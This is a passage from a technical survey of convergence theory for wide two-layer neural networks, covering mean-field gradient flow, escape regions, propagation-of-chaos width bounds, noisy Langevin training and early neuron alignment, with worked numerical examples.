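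The condition also explains why the theorem is compatible with the bad minima of earlier sections. The planar trap of Zimmermann and colleagues is a local minimum at every width, but all its neurons point in a few directions. Its loss is positive and some distribution has zero loss, so by step 2 the first variation is negative in some direction where the trap has no neurons. The trap remains a minimum only because small changes to the existing neurons cannot reach that direction. If the start covers all directions, some neurons always remain there. Similarly, a ReLU network is stuck if all its neurons are off for every example, but a start that covers all directions also includes neurons that are on.

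### ReLU networks and the convergence assumption

The output of a ReLU neuron, aσ(w·x), scales as the theorem requires, but it is not differentiable enough. Its derivative with respect to w is ax when w·x > 0 and zero when w·x < 0. Replacing w by −w swaps the two cases, however short w is, so the derivative jumps at w = 0 if a is not zero. Chizat and Bach conclude that the gradient flow is not well defined there, even for finite networks.

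They avoid the problem by parameterising the same functions differently. Each neuron has a fixed sign and computes ±σ(s(θ)·x), where s replaces each coordinate θᵢ with θᵢ|θᵢ|. The output still grows with the square of the weights, and the derivative is continuous if the inputs have a density. The theorem therefore covers this version of a ReLU network trained on the population loss, but not the usual version trained on a finite dataset. Their ReLU experiments used the usual parameterisation, and the results were consistent with the theorem's conclusion.

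The assumption that the flow converges is a larger gap. Convergence proofs usually need the trajectory to stay in a compact region and the loss not to be too flat near its stationary points. Chizat and Bach could establish neither under interesting conditions. Even in finite dimension, there are smooth functions on which a bounded gradient flow circles for ever. Chizat and Bach do not expect such behaviour, and they weaken the assumption somewhat. They require only that the distribution of directions converges, with each neuron weighted by its squared length, even if the individual neurons do not settle.

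If the infinite flow converges to a global minimum, a wide enough finite network also gets within any ε > 0 of the minimum loss. The infinite flow comes within ε/2 of the minimum loss at some time T, and a wide enough finite network has a loss within ε/2 of the infinite flow's at that time. The finite network's loss cannot rise afterwards, even if it stops following the infinite flow. Neither T nor the required width is known.

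### Escape regions

The cone in the proof depends on exact homogeneity, which most smooth activations lack. GELU and SiLU, smooth relatives of the ReLU common in modern networks, are neither homogeneous nor bounded, so Chizat and Bach's two theorems don't cover them. Petit and colleagues isolate the part of the argument that does not need homogeneity.

In their models the neuron's output is linear in its output weights, which may now form a vector a if the network has several outputs. The first variation then has the form G_μ(a, w) = g_μ(w)·a, and the flow moves the output weights with velocity −g_μ(w). Therefore

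d/dt (½‖a‖²) = −g_μ(w)·a = −G_μ(a, w).

A neuron's output weights grow as long as the first variation is negative at its current position. Petit and colleagues call a set of neurons an *escape region* for μ if it contains an open set and there are numbers η, ε > 0 such that every neuron starting in the set keeps a first variation of at most −η as long as the distribution stays within Wasserstein distance ε of μ.

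The flow cannot converge to μ if μ has an escape region. Suppose it did, so that after some time t₀ it stayed within ε of μ. If a share p of the neurons is in the region at t₀, the average squared length of the output weights at time t is at least 2ηp(t − t₀), which grows without bound and contradicts convergence. The share p is positive if the starting distribution has full support, meaning that it gives some probability to every region of weight space, because the flow preserves full support at all finite times. This argument covers the usual Gaussian start, whereas Chizat and Bach's theorem requires a bounded starting distribution.

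The proof still needs an escape region for every distribution that is not a global minimum, and this step depends on the activation. A neuron in a good place may drift away from it. With one output, we can consider the neurons with output weight a ≥ r > 0 and g_μ(w) ≤ −η. Their input weights move with velocity −a∇g(w), which lowers g further, so they stay in the region. For bounded activations, however, the slopes of g vanish when the input weights are very large, and small changes in the distribution could then push neurons out. Petit and colleagues found that the original proof for bounded activations did not rule this out, and they correct it by adding a condition on how the slopes decay.

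GELU and SiLU behave like the ReLU for large inputs, since their slopes tend to 1 for large positive inputs and 0 for large negative ones. When the weights are very large, the first variation is therefore approximately ‖a‖‖w‖ times a function of the directions of a and w. The escape region consists of neurons whose input and output weights are both large and of comparable size, and whose directions make this function negative. Both lengths grow exponentially, as in the homogeneous case, and remain comparable.

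With several outputs, the direction of a can also rotate as the neuron moves, so a neuron may lose its advantage even though its input weights are well placed. If ‖g_μ(w)‖² has a local maximum where it curves downwards in every direction, Petit and colleagues can construct a narrow tube in which the input weights follow the rotating output direction and the curvature keeps them inside.

| Activations | Outputs | Main extra condition | Finite training set? |
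|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid, tanh, softsign | one | g_μ has a suitable level at which its slope does not vanish | no |
| GELU, SiLU, Mish, ELU, softplus | any number | the large-weight limit of G_μ has such a level, other than zero | no |
| sigmoid, tanh, GELU, SiLU, Mish, softplus | any number | ‖g_μ‖² has a non-degenerate local maximum | yes |

The extra conditions must hold at every distribution that is not a global minimum. The conditions in the first two rows resemble Chizat and Bach's technical condition and are probably mild, because almost every level qualifies when the functions are sufficiently smooth. Petit and colleagues still have to assume them, since the smoothness of g_μ depends on the data distribution as well as the activation. The condition in the third row is more restrictive, and it is the only one available for tanh networks with several outputs. Petit and colleagues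 call this case a major open question.

The method also applies to a single attention layer with many heads, in a slightly simplified parameterisation. Unlike Chizat and Bach's theorem, it doesn't allow for a weight penalty.

All these results apply to gradient flow in the infinite-width limit, with output scale 1/m and an initialisation that covers weight space densely enough. The general theorems require either homogeneous neurons or one of the conditions in the table, and several also require the inputs to have a density, which excludes finite training sets. They rule out convergence to any non-optimal point, including traps that exist at all widths, but they don't cover flows that fail to converge. Only Mei and colleagues' Gaussian examples and their result for training with added noise hold without assuming convergence.

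## How many neurons does it take to follow the infinite-width dynamics?

Chizat and Bach proved that a finite network at output scale 1/m stays close to the infinite-width flow over any fixed training time if the width m is large enough, but they did not say how large. If the required width grows too quickly with training time, a guarantee for the infinite network is of little use for networks that anyone can train. Probabilists call the relevant property propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means independence. The neurons start as independent random draws, and the question is how nearly independent they remain while they interact through the shared errors.

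### Two copies of the same neurons

The standard proof is a coupling argument that compares two copies of m neurons drawn independently from the starting distribution μ₀. The first copy is the real network, in which each neuron moves according to the network's errors. The second copy consists of ideal neurons, which move as if they belonged to the infinite network. Ideal neurons do not influence one another, so at every time t they are m independent draws from the infinite network's distribution μₜ. The squared difference between their average output and the infinite network's output is therefore of order 1/m, however long training lasts.

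The last step is to bound the gap between each real neuron and its ideal twin. The gap starts at zero. The twins' velocities then differ because the real neurons have drifted, and because m neurons only approximate a continuous distribution. Suppose that a drift of δ changes a velocity by at most (L/2)·δ, where L is a constant. The gap then grows at a rate of at most (L/2)·δ plus a sampling error of order 1/√m. By Grönwall's inequality, which bounds quantities that grow this way, the gap at time t is at most of order e^(Lt/2)/√m. The squared output error is at most of order e^(Lt)/m, times a polynomial in d.

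If L = 1 and we ignore the polynomial, an error of 0.01 requires m = 100·eᵗ neurons, or about 2.2 million at time 10 and 49 billion at time 20. The bound remains useful up to times of order log d, since exp(L log d) = d^L is polynomial in d. Many problems take longer, because neurons in high dimension can stay near a saddle point for a long time before they align with a useful direction.

### Amplification and damping

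The exponential bound assumes that every neuron is always as sensitive as the most sensitive neuron at the worst moment. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, instead follow the gaps Δᵢ themselves. As long as the gaps are small, they obey

dΔᵢ/dt ≈ AᵢΔᵢ − (1/m) Σⱼ BᵢⱼΔⱼ + sampling error.

The matrix Aᵢ is minus the second derivative of the landscape G at the ideal neuron i. It widens the gap where G curves downwards and narrows it where G curves upwards. The matrices Bᵢⱼ are the averages of σ′(wᵢ·x)σ′(wⱼ·x)xxᵀ over the inputs. They appear because displaced neurons change the network's output, and gradient descent counteracts that change. Without the A term and the sampling error, the sum of the squared gaps could never grow. Neuron splitting involves the same decomposition into an inner Hessian, which can have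 either sign, and a remainder with no negative eigenvalues.

A simplified example shows how much the exponential bound overestimates the growth of differences between neurons. Suppose a neuron aligns with one target direction, and its alignment α grows at speed α³. If the alignments of two neurons differ by a small δ, this difference grows at the rate 3α²δ. The speed α³ also grows at 3α² times its own size, so δ and the speed increase by the same factor, which is 125 between α = 0.1 and α = 0.5. The exponential bound instead applies the largest amplification rate, 0.75, over the full 48 units of time this growth takes, which gives a factor of e³⁶, or about 4 × 10¹⁵.

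The damping term can cause trouble too. One neuron can enlarge its gap a hundredfold while leaving a saddle, pass some of the error to a second neuron through the interaction, and so on down a long chain. The error then grows exponentially, although no single neuron amplifies it by much. Glasgow and colleagues exclude such chains by assumption. Their conditions are:

- The activation is smooth, the inputs have light tails, all weight vectors have length 1 and the output weights are fixed.
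- A small displacement of one ideal neuron grows by at most a factor polynomial in d and the training time T.
- Averaged over the neurons that are not yet close to a teacher neuron, the effect of displacing any one neuron is at most of order 1/T.
- Close to each teacher neuron the landscape curves upwards, by at least a constant times the square root of the current loss.
- The teacher has a number of neurons that does not grow with d (or, for polynomial activations, its neurons span a fixed number of dimensions), and some symmetry of the problem carries any teacher neuron to any other. An orthonormal teacher has this symmetry, and so do two neurons at any angle.

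Under these conditions, a width m and a number of examples n polynomial in d and T are enough to keep the finite network close to the infinite one up to time T. Without the fourth condition, the best estimate their method gives at time T grows like e^√(CT) for some constant C.

They verified all the conditions for one family of problems, in which the teacher is a single neuron, the inputs are Gaussian and the activation's expansion in Hermite polynomials begins at degree q ≥ 4. (The section on targets with few relevant directions explains why this degree matters.) The theorem then requires m ≥ d^(13q) and n ≥ d^(11q). For q = 4, the training time is of order d and the required width is d⁵². If we ignore constants and set L = 1, d⁵² is smaller than the old requirement of eᵈ only when d exceeds about 300, at which point both exceed 10¹²⁸. The result is important because the required width is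 polynomial in d, but the bound is too large to guide the choice of width in practice.

Fixing the length of the weights matters because, if neurons can grow, the infinite network may learn in a way that no realistic network can copy. For q = 4 and a homogeneous activation, about a fraction e^(−√d) of the neurons start unusually well aligned with the target, and by growing exponentially they can fit it in a time of order √d. A network of polynomial width contains no such neurons and needs a time of order d. For d = 10,000, ignoring constants, the times are 100 and 10,000, and the fraction of well-aligned neurons is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Chizat and Bach's proof that the limit is a global minimum needs only a positive share of well-placed neurons, so it allows this kind of learning.

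Most of the other conditions are probably stronger than necessary. Glasgow and colleagues trained networks of various widths alongside much wider ones and looked for a target depending on a few directions that would make their outputs separate, but found none. Once m was large enough, the squared output difference fell at least as fast as 1/m in every example, including several that violate the conditions. They still believe that polynomial growth of a single displacement, for nearly all neurons, is necessary.

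### A bound that holds at all times

Glasgow and Bruna remove the time limit by using how fast the infinite network's loss falls. The matrix Aᵢ is an average of the network's errors multiplied by other bounded factors, so its size is at most a constant C times the square root of the loss. If the integral S of that square root over all training time is finite, the total amplification is at most e^(CS), however long training continues.

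The sampling error still pushes the neurons, and their gaps can become large in directions with little damping. A one-dimensional model shows why these gaps need not cause a large output error. Let a gap X obey dX/dt = −λX + e, where λ is the damping and e is a constant push. X approaches e/λ, and its contribution to the squared output error is λX². The push comes from an error in the network's output, so a direction that hardly affects the output also receives only a weak push, with e² ≤ λε² for a small ε. For ε = 0.01 and λ = 10⁻⁶, the gap can reach 10, but the squared output error is at most 0.0001. Glasgow and Bruna therefore bound the difference between the two networks' outputs without requiring their neurons to stay close.

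The linear equation for the gaps is accurate enough only up to a time of order m^(1/6). After that a simpler argument is available: the finite network's loss cannot rise, so both networks stay close to the target and hence to each other. If the infinite network's loss falls like t^(−c), it is of order m^(−c/6) at that time. The squared output difference is then at most of order

poly(d) · m^(−min(1, c/6))

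at all times, with high probability over the starting weights. The total S must be at most of order log d, so that e^(CS) is polynomial in d. It is finite when c > 2, because the integral of t^(−c/2) diverges at c = 2.

The explicit bound also divides m by a large factor, d·e^(20C(B + c/(c−2))). Here B ≥ 1 is the length of an initial plateau, and C ≥ 1 depends on the activation and the data. The table takes C = B = 1 and omits d, logarithms and further constants.

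| Decay of the infinite network's loss | Error bound | Neurons for error 0.01, from the power of m alone | Additional factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| t^(−2.4) | m^(−0.4) | 100,000 | 6 × 10⁶⁰ |
| t^(−3) | m^(−0.5) | 10,000 | 6 × 10³⁴ |
| t^(−6) | m^(−1) | 100 | 5 × 10²¹ |

None of these widths depends on how long training lasts. By the same analysis, training on n examples adds an error of order n^(−1/4), and using step size η adds an error of order η^(1/2). If the infinite network's loss falls faster than t^(−2), the numbers of neurons, examples and steps needed to reach a loss of ε are therefore at most polynomial in d/ε.

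Glasgow and Bruna tested whether the loss falls this fast. They trained both layers of a ReLU network with 32,768 neurons, to approximate an infinitely wide one, on targets that depend on one input coordinate. With 128 coordinates, the running total of the square root of the loss levelled off for all four targets by time 512. With two coordinates, it levelled off for the three smoother targets but kept growing for the roughest. In another test, with neurons on an ordinary sphere, training converged on a target whose neuron distribution was singular, meaning that it had no density, but the loss again fell too slowly.

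These runs are encouraging for smooth synthetic targets, but they use the ReLU, which the theorem does not cover because its gradients are unstable for very short weight vectors. Glasgow and Bruna also acknowledge that scaling laws measured on practical tasks often show slower decay. It is not known whether the finite network can diverge from the infinite one in those cases.

### How fast the infinite network converges

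The all-time bound is only as useful as the convergence rate that it takes as given, and Chizat and Bach had to assume that the flow converges at all. Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies*, prove convergence with a rate near the solution. Suppose that the target is itself an infinite network with neuron distribution ν. The population loss is then

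½ ∫∫ K(w, w′) d(μ − ν)(w) d(μ − ν)(w′), with K(w, w′) = E[σ(w·x)σ(w′·x)],

which statisticians call a kernel mean discrepancy between μ and ν. Training gradually reshapes μ into ν.

Fine-scale differences between μ and ν hardly change the network's output, so training corrects them slowly. In a simplified model with a uniform target and the kernel that corresponds to a ReLU network with d input coordinates, a ripple with ℓ waves shrinks at a rate proportional to ℓ^(−d). With d = 4, a ripple with ten waves takes 10,000 times as long to shrink as a ripple with one. Smoother distributions contain less fine ripple, so the loss falls faster, but still only polynomially.

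For ReLU networks with both layers trained and inputs uniform on a sphere, the theorem gives a loss of at most order t^(−c) with

c = 1 + 2(γ + 1)/d,

where the starting distribution has γ square-integrable derivatives and the target distribution has γ + 1. The proof requires γ ≥ d/2, which makes c at least 2 + 2/d. The loss then always falls faster than t^(−2), the speed that Glasgow and Bruna need, although their theorem does not cover ReLU networks. In high dimension the margin is thin. With d = 100 and γ = 50, c is 2.02, and the additional factor in the table above would be about e²⁰⁴⁰. To reach c = 3 the distributions need about d derivatives.

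The guarantee is local because the starting loss must lie below an unspecified threshold. Both distributions must have a density bounded away from zero in every direction, which excludes teachers with finitely many neurons. Both must also be unchanged when w becomes −w, and all output weights must be positive, so the network can represent only even functions, up to an added constant. Chizat and colleagues cite the bad minima that Safran and Shamir certified as a sign that some restriction to nearby starts may be necessary. But in their experiments with two input coordinates and 800 neurons, every run converged to the target, at rates close to the predicted ones or slightly faster.

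### Targets that no width makes easy

Rates like these depend on a target that a network can represent with weights of moderate size. Wojtowytsch and E (2020), in *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, prove that training can otherwise be extremely slow, even with infinitely many neurons and unlimited data. The loss falls at a rate equal to the neurons' average squared speed and can fall only by a finite amount, so the average squared length of the weights grows at most in proportion to training time t. That average bounds the network's path norm, a measure of its size. But for some targets with bounded slope in d dimensions, no network with path norm κ has a root-mean-square error much below κ^(−2/(d−2)). Since κ grows at most in proportion to t, the loss, which is the mean squared error, cannot fall faster than about t^(−4/(d−2)) for these targets.

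At that rate, reducing the loss tenfold takes 10^((d−2)/4) times as long, which is a factor of 100 for d = 10 and ten million for d = 30. Extra neurons cannot speed this up, because the limit comes from how far the weights can move.

Na and Yang (2025), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization*, extend the result to smoother targets. For every r < d/2, there is a target with r continuous derivatives whose loss cannot fall faster than about t^(−4r/(d−2r)). With d = 20, this rate is t^(−0.22) for r = 1 and t^(−2) for r = 5. For r up to d/4, the loss for some targets cannot fall faster than t^(−2), so the bound of Glasgow and Bruna cannot cover them. Na and Yang also prove a version for finite networks with activations such as z², whose slope grows with z. Targets with more than d/2 + 1 derivatives have a ReLU representation of finite path norm, so this obstruction does not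 arise for them.

These are worst cases, and in Wojtowytsch and E's experiments the effect of dimension depended on the target. They trained 1,500 ReLU neurons on 20,000 examples at several input dimensions. The loss curves were almost indistinguishable across dimensions for a target that an infinite ReLU network represents exactly, but training slowed noticeably as the dimension grew for a target built from the largest input coordinate, which has no such representation.

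The coupling results assume output scale 1/m, independent random starting weights and smooth activations, and their proofs fix the output weights. Glasgow and colleagues' result holds up to a polynomial training time for symmetric teachers with few neurons, while Glasgow and Bruna's holds for all times if the infinite network's loss falls fast enough. The convergence rate for ReLU networks applies only to infinite networks that start close to a smooth target. The lower bounds on training time assume inputs uniform on a cube and hold for any starting weights with a finite average square. These results are all for training without noise. Adding noise can replace the assumption about the loss, but training then often takes exponentially long.

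## Does adding noise to training give a guarantee with a rate?

If we add random noise to training at output scale 1/m, we no longer have to assume that the infinitely wide network converges or that its loss falls quickly. The training objective falls exponentially, but the rate contains a constant that can be extremely small.

Mean-field Langevin dynamics adds weight decay and an independent random kick for every neuron to each step of gradient descent. If u = (a, w) again stands for all the weights of a neuron, the update is

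uᵢ ← uᵢ − η∇G_μ(uᵢ) − ηβuᵢ + √(2ητ) zᵢ.

Here η is the step size, G_μ is the first variation of the loss, which is the landscape that every neuron descends, β is the strength of the weight decay, zᵢ is a fresh standard Gaussian vector, and τ is the temperature, which sets the amount of noise.

In the limit of infinite width and small steps, the noise spreads the distribution of neurons like heat. This has the same effect as giving neurons at u an extra velocity −τ∇log μ(u), which points from crowded regions to emptier ones. With V_μ(u) = G_μ(u) + (β/2)‖u‖², the total velocity is −∇(V_μ + τ log μ). Training is therefore the Wasserstein gradient flow of

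F_τ(μ) = F(μ) + (β/2) ∫ ‖u‖² dμ + τ ∫ log μ dμ.

The last integral is the negative entropy, which is low when the neurons are spread out. Without weight decay they would spread for ever.

### A single stationary distribution

The loss F is convex in μ, the weight-decay term is linear, and the negative entropy is strictly convex. If two different distributions both minimised F_τ, an equal mixture of them would have a lower value, so there is only one minimiser μ*.

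The flow cannot stop anywhere else. Noise puts some neurons everywhere, so no low point of the landscape stays empty, and the flow stops only if V_μ + τ log μ is constant over the whole weight space. For a convex problem this condition implies a global minimum, and it gives

μ*(u) ∝ e^(−V_{μ*}(u)/τ).

Take the earlier example in which the network's output is the average of wᵢ² and the target is 1. Without noise, training never moved if all neurons started at zero. With β = τ = 0.1, the output f obeys

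df/dt = (1 − f)(4f + 0.2),

so it leaves zero at once and reaches 0.99 at about t = 1.8. Without noise or weight decay, every distribution with an average w² of 1 is a minimiser. With them, only the standard Gaussian is.

Because F_τ keeps falling and weight decay stops neurons from escaping to infinity, the flow converges to μ*. Mei and colleagues proved this but gave no convergence rate.

### The exponential rate

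Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki (2022), in *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, and Chizat (2022), in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, independently found the rate with the same short proof. It compares μ with the distribution ν ∝ e^(−V_μ/τ), in which the neurons would settle if the landscape stopped changing. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(μ‖ν) = ∫ log(μ/ν) dμ measures the difference between them and is zero only if they are equal. The distribution ν satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with constant ρ > 0 if, for every μ,

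KL(μ‖ν) ≤ (1/2ρ) ∫ ‖∇log(μ/ν)‖² dμ.

The neurons' velocity is −τ∇log(μ/ν), so F_τ falls at the rate τ² ∫ ‖∇log(μ/ν)‖² dμ. By the inequality, this is at least 2ρτ² KL(μ‖ν). Convexity of F shows that the excess F_τ(μ) − F_τ(μ*) is at most τ KL(μ‖ν), so F_τ falls at a rate of at least 2ρτ times its excess. This is a PL inequality for distributions, and it gives

F_τ(μₜ) − F_τ(μ*) ≤ e^(−2ρτt) · (its value at t = 0).

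The bound holds at every temperature and from every start where F_τ is finite, if the same ρ works for every landscape V_μ. For a finite training set, Nitanda and colleagues also show that τ KL(μ‖ν) equals the gap between the objective and a computable lower bound on its minimum. A user can therefore estimate how far the objective is above its minimum without knowing the minimum.

### Why the constant can be tiny

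If G_μ were zero, ν would be a Gaussian, and its log-Sobolev constant would be β/τ. Suppose now that each neuron's output lies between −K and K, and that the loss is the logistic loss used for classification, whose slope is at most 1. Then G_μ also lies between −K and K. It multiplies the Gaussian density by a factor between e^(−K/τ) and e^(K/τ), and a standard result says that such a change reduces the constant by at most a factor e^(2K/τ). Hence

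ρ ≥ (β/τ) e^(−2K/τ).

The exponential reflects a physical effect. Noise at temperature τ takes a time of order e^(h/τ) to carry a neuron over a hill of height h, and the bound allows for hills as high as 2K. With K = 1 and β = 0.1, it gives these training times:

| Temperature τ | Lower bound on ρ | Time to cut the excess a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 260 |
| 0.5 | 0.0037 | 1,900 |
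| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.05 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10¹⁸ |

Raising the temperature τ lowers the bound on training time, but the added noise makes the final network worse. It raises the original objective by an amount of order τ log(1/τ), which is about 0.23 at τ = 0.1 and 0.15 at τ = 0.05, ignoring constants. Lowering τ from 0.1 to 0.05 gives this modest improvement but multiplies the bound on training time by about 500 million.

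These times are upper bounds, and real training can be much faster. Nitanda and colleagues trained 1,000 tanh neurons on 1,000 examples at a temperature of 0.01, where the guaranteed rate is negligible, yet the gap to the lower bound nearly closed.

Gradually lowering the temperature removes the final error, but convergence is still slow. Chizat proves that with τ = c/log t, for a large enough constant c, the original objective approaches its minimum at a rate of log log t / log t. Ignoring constants, that is 0.19 after a million units of time and 0.12 after a trillion. Faster cooling can fail even for neurons that do not interact. In Chizat's experiment, however, the noise decayed much faster than the theorem allows, and 50 particles still consistently did better with it than with noiseless gradient descent, which got stuck in worse minima.

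One way around the problem is to accept a loss within a fixed factor of a positive minimum. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics for Signed Measures via a Bilevel Approach* (2024) lowers the temperature in stages and proves fast convergence to that accuracy when the neurons lie in a compact space and the landscape's height is at most a constant times the current loss. Under that bound, the height shrinks as training reduces the loss, so the temperature can be lowered with it.

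The bounds on ρ above exclude ordinary ReLU networks, whose neurons are neither bounded nor smooth. Chizat shows that the theorem covers quadratic neurons if the loss has a bounded slope and the weight decay is strong enough. But weight decay above his threshold makes the zero network optimal for the noiseless objective, because any neuron then adds more to the penalty than it can remove from the loss. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence to a network that has learned almost nothing.

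### Finite networks and finite steps

Noise also helps a finite network stay close to the infinite one, because both move towards the same distribution and old errors fade. Chen, Ren and Wang (2022), in *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics*, prove that the m neurons approach m independent draws from μ* at an exponential rate that does not depend on m, up to an average squared distance of order 1/m per neuron. They apply the log-Sobolev inequality to one neuron at a time, with the others held fixed.

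Suzuki, Wu and Nitanda (2023), in *Convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*, extend this to finite steps and gradients computed on random batches. After k steps, the expected excess per neuron is at most

e^(−ρτηk/2) · (its starting value) + 4C/(ρτm) + terms that vanish with the step size and the gradient noise.

The constant C contains a term proportional to τ², so the width error includes a term of order τ/(ρm). In the example above, with the remaining constants set to 1, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 59,000 neurons at τ = 1 and 4 × 10¹⁰ at τ = 0.1. The number of steps grows faster as ρ shrinks, like 1/ρ². According to Chen, Nitanda and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Analysis of Neural Networks in Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Regression*, Nitanda removed ρ from the width error in 2024. The training time still depends on ρ.

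Convexity of F in the distribution is important here. Monmarché (2026), in *Equivalence between N-particle log-Sobolev inequalities and non-linear Łojasiewicz inequalities*, discusses a model of a magnet in which F is not convex. Below a critical temperature, the infinite system has two minimisers, and m particles need a time of order e^(cm) to reach equilibrium. He proves that, for a broad class of models with a single minimiser, if the infinite system satisfies a PL inequality, the convergence rate of the finite systems stays bounded away from zero as m grows.

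### Does newer work avoid the exponential constant?

Wang and Chizat (2026), in *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*, prove that near the minimiser the flow converges at a rate of at least 2τ times the Poincaré constant of μ*. This constant governs how fast independent noisy neurons settle in the final landscape. It is never smaller than the log-Sobolev constant of μ*, and it does not depend on the landscapes earlier in training.

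The local rate can still be exponentially small if the final landscape has high hills. But if the final network's errors are of order τ, G_{μ*}/τ stays bounded and the exponential factor disappears from the local rate. The theorem does not bound how long training takes to get close to μ*, so the global guarantee still contains ρ.

*The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Shang, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026) studies the final distribution, μ*. When the target depends on a few hidden directions of Gaussian inputs, the neurons in μ* cluster near those directions at low temperature, even though the entropy term penalises clustering. The clusters appear below a temperature threshold of order 1. For a target with one hidden direction, the prediction error below this threshold is of order d/n, up to logarithms. This shows that noisy training can learn features,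 but the result describes only the limit of training and does not show how to reach it faster.

### Noise as a way to control the tangent kernel

Tsipory and colleagues return to the tangent-kernel argument, which needs the kernel's smallest eigenvalue to stay positive, and don't use log-Sobolev constants. Because noise eventually moves the weights far from their start, they control the weights' probability distribution instead of the distance the weights travel.

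The standard version of their theorem for shallow networks uses an output scale of α = 1 and Gaussian starting weights, with variance 1/m in the output layer. Weight decay pulls each weight towards zero with a strength of τ divided by that weight's starting variance. Noise and weight decay alone would therefore leave the starting distribution unchanged. With the empirical loss L included, the stationary distribution is proportional to the starting distribution times e^(−L/τ).

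The second law of thermodynamics, in its form for random processes, says that the distribution of the weights can only get closer to the stationary one. At a moderate starting loss the two are not too far apart at the start, so the distribution can never move very far from where it began. For any event A, such as the kernel having a small eigenvalue, Tsipory and colleagues' change-of-measure inequality implies that

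P(A at time t) ≤ C · P(A at the start)^(cτ),

for constants C and c. For example, with c = 1 and τ = 0.001, an event with starting probability e^(−10,000) has probability at most C·e^(−10) at any later time.

Let λ₁ be the smallest eigenvalue of the n × n matrix with entries E[σ(w·xⱼ)σ(w·xₗ)], where w follows the starting distribution. It plays the role that λ₀ has without noise. At the start, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is at least of order λ₁m, except with a probability of about e^(−mλ₁/n), up to constants and logarithms. Raising this probability to the power τ leaves it small only if m is well above n/(λ₁τ). The noise must also be weak, with τ at most of order λ₁/n, because it constantly pushes the loss up. Together these conditions require a width of at least order (n/λ₁)², up to logarithms. The expected loss then satisfies

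E[L(t)] ≤ L∞ + (E[L(0)] − L∞) · e^(−cλ₁mt/n).

The exponent does not depend on the temperature τ, but the noise leaves a loss floor L∞ of about τn/λ₁ when the network is wide enough. Lowering this floor to ε requires τ of order ελ₁/n and width m of order n²/(ελ₁²). With n = 10,000, λ₁ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this means about 10¹⁰ neurons, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is far more than the order n^(5/3) needed without noise. With output scale 1/√m, the width required by the noisy theorem rises to order n³/ε. In experiments, the loss levelled off at values proportional to τ.

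The noise cannot be much stronger if the theorem is to allow arbitrary labels. Tsipory and colleagues cite a bound by Harel and colleagues under which the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most

√((L(0)/τ + ln(n/δ)) / 2n)

with probability 1 − δ. For n = 10,000, L(0) = 1, τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, this is 0.075. If the labels are random signs, no network has an expected test loss below ½, so the training loss must stay above about 0.42. At τ = 1/n the bound is 0.71 and excludes nothing.

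Shallow networks reach zero loss if training switches from noisy to noiseless gradient flow after a time of order n/(λ₁m), up to logarithms. By then the loss is low and the kernel is still well conditioned, so the usual argument works from the current weights instead of the initial ones. In the paper's main example, a width of order n², up to logarithms, is enough if d is much smaller than √n, and the probability of failure is of order d/√n. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, this probability is about 0.1, before constants. The proof does not cover deeper networks.

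A network can move away from its starting weights without learning features. The second-law argument also shows that the divergence between the weights' distribution at time t and at the start is at most E[L(0)]/τ. Divided among the m neurons, this is at most about λ₁/n each for a starting loss of 1. With n = 10,000 and λ₁ = 1, the expected share of neurons in any region of weight space changes by less than one percentage point. The gradients in these runs probably turn because noise reshuffles the neurons, while their overall distribution stays close to its random start. Tsipory and colleagues leave open whether the network learns features, and could not extend their proof to the output scale 1/m.

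The mean-field theorems assume output scale 1/m, weight decay and constant noise, and those with explicit rates mostly also assume bounded smooth neurons. They allow any data distribution and any start where F_τ is finite, but they guarantee reaching a minimum of F_τ, not of the loss. Tsipory and colleagues assume a Gaussian start with matching weight decay, a bounded smooth activation, inputs of equal length, bounded labels and a width of at least order (n/λ₁)². Their result covers the expected training loss at all times and does not require the weights to stay near their start, but it does not describe the landscape.

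## When does a moderately wide network fit its data, and when does it get stuck?

The tangent-kernel proofs need a width polynomial in n, and the mean-field theorems need infinitely many neurons or added noise. Most networks that people train meet neither condition. For ReLU networks between these extremes, whether gradient flow fits a finite training set depends largely on how the inputs lie relative to one another. Gradient flow can fit a thousand examples with a few dozen neurons if the inputs are nearly at right angles, but even with infinitely many neurons it may fail to fit three examples whose inputs are strongly correlated.

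### Neurons turn before they grow

Take output scale α = 1 and starting weights of size λ/√m, which is equivalent to α = 1/m with starting weights of size λ. Under gradient flow, a neuron with input weights w and output weight a obeys

dw/dt = aD and da/dt = w·D, with D = (1/n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)) xⱼ,

where the sum runs over the examples that switch the neuron on. If λ is small, the network's output is almost zero at first, so D is approximately the sum of yⱼxⱼ/n over those examples. It depends on the data and the neuron's own on/off pattern, and the neurons do not yet influence one another.

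Two consequences follow from these equations. First, a² and ‖w‖² change at the same rate, 2a(w·D), so their difference stays constant throughout training. A neuron that starts with |a| > ‖w‖ keeps this property, and its output weight never changes sign, because a = 0 would require ‖w‖² to be negative. Second, the ratio v = w/a obeys

dv/dt = D − (v·D)v,

which does not contain λ. The neuron therefore turns at a speed that does not depend on its size. Its size grows at most like e^(‖D‖t), so growing from λ to 1 takes a time of at least ln(1/λ)/‖D‖. If λ is small enough, most neurons finish turning while they are still tiny. Theorists call this early alignment.

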